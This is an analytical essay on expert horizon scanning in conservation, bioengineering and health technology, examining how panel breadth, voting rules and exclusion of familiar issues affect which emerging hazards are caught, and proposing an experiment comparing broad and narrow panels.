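The experts in the nanotechnology survey rated 14 uses that the researchers had chosen, so they could not report a danger that was missing from the list. The organisers of a horizon scan instead ask people to name issues that few others have noticed, and a panel then votes on which ones to publish. Breadth of expertise may help at the first stage by bringing in more issues, but it may do harm at the second, because panellists from other fields can vote down an issue that only a specialist understands.

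### How the conservation scan works

William Sutherland, a zoologist at Cambridge, has led a yearly scan of emerging issues for wildlife since 2009. A panel of 26 scientists, practitioners and policymakers produced the edition that Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues describe in *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*. Their work ranges from polar seas to the wildlife trade, but nearly all of the panel's members are in conservation or a related science, so the panel is moderately broad in the strict sense.

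Members could submit issues from their own research or from other people, and they consulted about 700 people by email, on social media and in conversation. Five of the final 15 issues came from outside the panel, including the plastic cable that military drones leave behind and the effect of weight-loss drugs on farmland. An agency can therefore widen its search by having panel members consult outsiders, without giving up any of its ten seats.

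Members decide which of the outsiders' ideas to pass on, and each can submit only a few issues, so asking more people gives members more to choose from but doesn't lengthen the list much. According to *Scanning the horizon for emerging environmental threats and opportunities*, the panel for 2024 reached more than 1,700 people, yet it started with 96 issues, the same number as the panel for 2026. *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2025* also reports 96 issues, from a panel of 32.

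For the 2026 scan, the organisers merged duplicates and removed six issues about current funding, which left 88 issues. Each member privately scored all 88 from 1 to 1,000 for novelty and potential impact. Members received the list in one of three orders, so that tiredness would not always disadvantage the same issues. The organisers then converted the scores to ranks and kept roughly the top 40%.

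They also dropped issues that more than 55% of members had heard of because, as Wintle and colleagues explain, panels otherwise drift towards important but familiar topics. The rule's effect depends on who is on the panel. A panel of ten molecular biologists would drop a hazard that every molecular biologist knows, while a panel with only one would keep it, even though the hazard was no newer.

Members could propose restoring an issue that had been cut for ranking too low or being too well known, and the panel restored one. That left 35 issues. Each member investigated four or five that they had not submitted, so every issue had several informed judges, even if only one member had known about it before. After the workshop, the panel published the 15 issues with the best median ranks in the second vote.

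### How a panel can vote out what one member knows

An unfamiliar issue is most at risk of being dropped in the first vote, because nobody has yet explained it. Suppose ten panellists score a hazard that only the toxicologist recognises. The toxicologist gives it 950 and the other nine give it 400, for a mean of 455. A familiar issue that everyone scores at 600 would rank well above it, and even the maximum score of 1,000 from the toxicologist would raise the hazard's mean only to 460. If the toxicologist could explain the hazard and the others then raised their scores to 600, its mean would be 635 and it would rank above the familiar issue.

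In three recent scans, at least half the issues fell before the discussion:

| | Bioengineering 2017 | Bioengineering 2020 | Conservation 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 27 | 38 | 26 |
| Issues in the first vote | 70 | 83 | 88 |
| Issues discussed | 34 | 41 | 35 |
| Issues published | 20 | 20 | 15 |

The result also depends on how the organisers combine the scores. One member's score, however high, can hardly change a median rank, and even a third of the panel may not change it much. If eight of 26 members rank an issue first and the other 18 rank it twentieth, its median rank is 20 but its mean rank is about 14. Averaging therefore gives a minority more influence, whether it is well or badly informed.

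A broad panel probably loses more issues in voting than a narrow one, because fewer of its members understand any given issue. *Scanning the horizon for emerging environmental threats and opportunities*, by an ecologist who helped run a climate scan in New Zealand, reports that agreement is harder on a panel of many disciplines because people vote on issues outside their expertise. In the invented example, the broad panel noticed a hazard 42% of the time and the narrow panel 26%. The broad panel would lose its lead if voting removed more than about 38% of the hazards it noticed and none of those the narrow panel noticed.

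Organisers can keep the issues a panel rejects and reconsider them later. *Integrating horizon scanning and strategic risk prioritisation using a weight of evidence* (Garnett, Lickorish and colleagues, 2016) describes a three-year scanning programme for the British government. When experts judged an issue too implausible to pursue, the scanners stored it in a database and considered it again in later scans. An agency could do the same with any hazard that only one panellist thinks is worth pursuing, and ask a second specialist to look at it.

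### The first conservation scan, ten years later

In *Ten years on* (2019), Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues reassessed the 15 issues that the first panel chose in 2009. They used a short review of each topic, article counts and importance scores, and judged that five issues had grown a great deal, including microplastic pollution, synthetic meat and the use of mobile phones to collect environmental data. Six had developed moderately, one had had little effect and three had not emerged.

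The panel seems to have spotted its topics early. In a 2010 survey of the conservation organisations most likely to know about them, 77% had not heard of microplastics as an issue, 54% had not heard of synthetic meat and 31% had not heard of the use of mobile phones. Only about a dozen organisations took part, so 77% is roughly ten of them. By 2018, awareness of all 15 topics had risen, but the share of organisations working on a topic had risen for only nine and fallen for six.

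The success rate is harder to interpret. If the 15 issues are representative of those the method selects, five successes are consistent with a long-run rate of about 15% to 58%. Scientists also publish more each year on almost every topic, so a rising number of articles doesn't prove that a topic has become more important. The best comparison would be with the issues that the panel rejected in 2009. If a third of those had also grown a great deal, the voting would not have helped the panel pick out the issues that grew.

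The reviewers were not independent of the scan either. All nine were among the 23 people who produced *A Horizon Scan of Global Conservation Issues for 2016* (Ockendon, Broad and colleagues, 2015), a later edition in the same series. They knew the subject well, but they had a reason to want their method to succeed, and "moderate" development leaves a lot of room for judgment.

The 2026 panel revisited only six of the 15 issues in that 2016 edition. One was the rise of artificial superintelligence, which Sutherland and colleagues say has developed rapidly. Another was unregulated fishing in the central Arctic Ocean as the ice melts. An international agreement that took effect in 2021 bans such fishing for at least 16 years, so the harm may never happen, but nobody can tell whether the scan helped prevent it. A reviewer who counted only harms that occurred would call this a false alarm, even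 if the danger was real and governments acted in time.

### Bioengineering: two panels, two lists

Bioengineering scans are closer to the agency's problem because the panels looked for new risks and opportunities in a technology that combines biology, medicine and security. *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* (Wintle, Boehm and colleagues, 2017) reports the first of these scans. Its 27 participants, all based in Britain or the United States, came from the natural sciences, engineering, the social sciences and the humanities, and some had expertise in industry, security and policy.

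They agreed very little in the first vote. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.15, and the median correlation between two members' scores was 0.11. Wintle and colleagues call the agreement "substantial", but the test they cite shows only that it was greater than chance. Low agreement makes a panel's list depend heavily on who happens to be on it. If the average correlation between two members' scores is r, the average scores of two separate panels of n people from the same pool should correlate at

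nr / [1 + (n − 1)r].

With r = 0.11, two panels of 21 would correlate at 0.72 and two panels of ten at 0.55. Two ten-person panels would therefore produce noticeably different lists even with the same mix of fields.

The panel's mix of fields did not determine which subjects made the final list. More participants worked on food, agriculture and the environment than on health, yet medical issues dominated the final 20. Wintle and colleagues suggest that this reflects the importance people place on health and the larger investment in medical research.

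The panel also excluded some issues for reasons unrelated to their importance. It left out the extreme risks from small groups with malicious intent because bioengineers already discussed them widely. It rejected other ideas as too improbable or too distant, including xenobiology (the design of organisms with an unfamiliar biochemistry) and neural cells engineered to connect better with computers. Participants also voted to remove brain–machine interfaces as outside the scan's scope. An agency that treated such a list as a ranking of dangers would overlook hazards the panel considered serious.

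Later panels listed some of the rejected subjects. In 2020, the next bioengineering panel listed electronic probes that mimic neurons and might give people new senses. The 2026 conservation panel listed the possible risks of mirror cells, whose molecules would be mirror images of natural ones and which might evade immune systems. Mirror cells overlap with xenobiology, though the 2017 panel may have meant something else by that term. The 2017 panel was not necessarily wrong to reject these subjects, since all the research behind the neural probes was less than three years old in 2020. But their return is a good reason to record what a panel rejects.

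### What changed in 2020

*Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* (Kemp, Adam and colleagues, 2020) describes the second panel, which had 38 participants from six continents. Of these, 39% worked in the humanities or social sciences, and half had not taken part in 2017. The new list was very different from the 2017 list, with more attention to climate change and to who pays for research. It included the growing influence of philanthropists on what biologists study.

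The second list may differ from the first because the panel was broader, because the organisers had adopted a wider definition of bioengineering, or because three years of new research had appeared. Kemp and colleagues mention all three explanations but can't separate them. The low agreement in 2017 suggests a fourth, that another panel of the same kind would also have produced a different list. A more direct test would compare how natural scientists and social scientists scored the same issues, but neither scan reports this.

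The panel lost some of its geographic breadth before the final vote. Thirteen of the 38 participants, including those from Peru, Zambia and Malaysia, could not attend the workshop. The share from the humanities and social sciences barely changed, at 36%.

Eleven of the 20 issues on the final list had ranked outside the top 20 in the first vote. Kemp and colleagues take this as a sign that the discussion changed people's minds. It probably did, but a third of the first voters did not take part in the second vote, which would also have changed the order. A random draw of 20 from the 41 shortlisted issues would have included about ten from outside the first top 20. Among the shortlisted issues, then, ranking in the top 20 in the first vote was almost unrelated to whether an issue was published. This casts doubt on the earlier decision to eliminate 42 issues using the same scores, although the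 scores may have been better at identifying the weakest issues than at ranking the stronger ones.

The organisers tried several ways to protect unusual ideas. At least two "cynics" researched each shortlisted issue, and the person who had proposed it had to stay silent until three others had spoken. The organisers also secretly asked two participants to act as devil's advocates and propose more speculative issues. Four of the nine issues these two proposed reached the final list, whereas Kemp and colleagues point out that two ordinary participants would have had about one between them. But the devil's advocates also proposed more issues than most people did. Per issue, 44% of theirs succeeded, compared with 22% of everyone else's, and luck alone would produce at least four successes out of nine about 14% of the time. This is weak evidence for a promising idea that costs nothing.

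None of these measures made the final list much more novel. On average, 69% of participants had already heard of each issue on it, compared with 71% for the shortlist. At least half of the 20 issues would have failed the conservation scan's 55% rule. The list mostly contained issues the panel already knew about, rather than ones that a single member had noticed and the rest had missed. It could still have been useful to outsiders, because specialists in bioengineering may know about many developments that governments don't.

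### Which of the feared harms appeared

Kemp and colleagues report developments in four of the 20 issues from 2017. The clearest case of a feared harm is human embryo editing, which the 2017 panel warned was advancing with little international discussion of the right to use it. In November 2018, a year after the list was published, the researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of two girls with edited genomes. The panel was right to expect trouble, but its warning was not especially early, because scientists were already editing embryos in laboratories when it met.

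Military funding of bioengineering, another of the panel's concerns, also remained high, continuing an existing trend, but it hasn't been shown to have hurt anyone. The other two developments were benefits. Researchers raised plant yields by improving photosynthesis, and vaccine developers adapted methods designed for other viruses to COVID-19. Kemp and colleagues don't say what happened with the remaining 16 issues, so a success rate can't be calculated from the four successes.

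The 2020 panel raised new concerns about misuse. One was that companies offering automated laboratories over the internet might run an experiment without asking what it was for. Another was that governments might use drugs that act on the brain to make a population more submissive. The panel expected the first to matter within five years and the second only after ten or more.

### A health scan tested like a diagnostic test

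Britain's National Horizon Scanning Centre, which warned the health service about new medical technologies, has had a more demanding check. *Assessing the accuracy of forecasting* (2004), published in the *International Journal of Technology Assessment in Health Care*, treats the centre's predictions like the results of a medical test. Experts judged each technology's actual impact three to five years after the prediction. The published percentages and their margins of error are consistent with roughly these numbers:

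| | Large impact | Little impact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre predicted a large impact | 5 | 30 | 35 |
| Centre predicted little impact | 2 | 81 | 83 |
| **Total** | **7** | **111** | **118** |

The centre identified 5 of the 7 important technologies, a sensitivity of 71%, and correctly dismissed 81 of the 111 unimportant ones, a specificity of 73%. Its predictions of a large impact were right only 14% of the time, while its predictions of little impact were right 98% of the time.

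The 14% is low mainly because few technologies turned out to matter. Even a fairly accurate test produces more false alarms than correct warnings when only 6% of cases are positive. An agency might accept 30 false alarms to get five correct warnings if examining each technology more closely takes few resources. The 98% is less impressive than it sounds, because someone who dismissed every technology would have been right 94% of the time.

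The estimate of sensitivity is very imprecise because it is based on only seven important technologies. Its 95% confidence interval is 36% to 92%, and one more success would have raised the estimate to 86%. Comparing a broad panel with a narrow one would take many more cases. The study also relied on expert opinion to decide which technologies had mattered. In addition, a warning from the centre could itself reduce a technology's impact, since such systems exist partly to control how quickly hospitals adopt new treatments.

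The centre's misses could be identified because it had recorded predictions of little impact as well as large impact. Such a table would omit any technology the centre had never heard of, so its sensitivity to all technologies that later mattered may have been lower than 71%.

### Why misses are rarely counted

The conservation and bioengineering reviews can show how many published issues grew, but not how many important issues the panels failed to publish. To count those, someone would have to decide which important developments of the following decade fell within the scan's scope and whether there had been some sign of them at the time, and people would disagree about both. The length of the list also limits the share of important issues a panel can catch. If 50 new issues became important and the panel published 15, it could have caught at most 30% of them.

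Mongabay's *15 forces that could reshape conservation in the next 10 years* (2025) reports that the conservation scanners value the exercise less for prediction than for other benefits, and Kemp and colleagues say the purpose of scanning is to prepare society. These aims are reasonable, but a panel that repeatedly misses important hazards doesn't prepare anyone for them. Garnett and colleagues list the lack of meaningful evaluation among the problems that British and Australasian government scanners have faced.

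A scan can miss an issue in several ways, each with a different remedy. If nobody submitted the issue, the organisers should have asked more people or different ones. If somebody submitted it and the panel voted it down, recruiting more widely would not have helped, but a longer shortlist or an easier way to restore rejected issues might have. If the panel dropped it as too well known, the rules for excluding familiar issues were at fault.

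Researchers could begin counting the second kind now, because Kemp and colleagues published the anonymous score sheets for their scan. An independent group could check what has happened since 2019 to the 63 issues that did not reach the final list, and whether those that grew had received high scores from a few participants and low scores from the rest, as one would expect if voting tends to eliminate specialist knowledge.

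### Searching without a panel

Some scanning systems do not use a vote. The International Biosecurity Intelligence System, which Wintle and colleagues describe in their guide to scanning, collects news, research and social media posts about animal, plant and marine diseases. Registered users promote important reports and demote irrelevant ones. The system picked up a report of oyster herpes virus on a British farm that had bought used equipment from an infected farm in France. Further searches showed that other businesses closed by the disease were selling their equipment abroad. The Australian government then began to decontaminate all used aquaculture equipment on arrival.

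A single report was enough in this example, and no panel had to rank it against 87 others. The report concerned a known disease spreading by an unexpected route, which is easier to search for than a hazard nobody has named.

Two of the 88 issues submitted for the 2026 conservation scan turned out to have been prepared with generative AI. The panel examined them more closely than the others, and neither reached the final 15. This is very weak evidence about AI's ability to propose issues, because two issues picked at random would both have missed the final 15 about 69% of the time.

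### The experiment nobody has reported

None of these scans or the reviews of them compared a broad panel with a narrow one on the same material. In *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa*, Handley, Joseph and colleagues (2026) had 14 professionals from different sectors choose ten issues, but they had no second panel from a single sector. According to *Scanning the horizon for emerging environmental threats and opportunities*, the ten-year review found that the choice of experts does not appear to bias the topics, but only a comparison between different panels could establish that.

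An agency could compare narrow and broad panels on its gene-editing technique. It would recruit 44 molecular biologists and 36 people from other fields, such as ecology, medicine, law and farming. Four narrow panels would each have ten molecular biologists. Four broad panels would each have one molecular biologist and one person from each of nine other fields. The agency would need several panels of each kind because two panels with the same make-up can produce very different lists.

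Everyone would submit three issues after the same amount of preparation. The organisers would remove the submitters' names and have each panel vote on two lists, one from a broad panel and one from a narrow panel. This would separate the effect of breadth on finding issues from its effect on choosing between them. A broad panel might be better at finding issues but worse at choosing between them, in which case the agency should collect hazards from many fields and let specialists decide which to investigate.

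The organisers would keep a record of every rejected issue. Five and ten years later, people with no connection to the panels would list the hazards that had emerged, without seeing what the panels had written. Researchers could then calculate how many of these each panel had submitted, shortlisted and published. If broad panels identified 40% of the hazards and narrow ones 25%, an experiment with four panels of each kind would need about 37 hazards for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, and more if panels tended to identify the same ones. A single technique may not produce that many, so the experiment might have to cover several technologies.

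The ten-year wait is probably a bigger obstacle than money. The Applied Ecologist's *Conservation issues on the horizon* (2019) puts the conservation scan's annual budget at £9,000, so eight panels might cost about £72,000, plus payment for the experts' time. For a quicker answer, the agency could give the panels the original plans for projects that later had unpublished accidents or near misses, and count how many of the causes each panel identifies. This would test whether people from many fields notice more of the hazards in a plan, but not whether they notice the first signs of a new technology.
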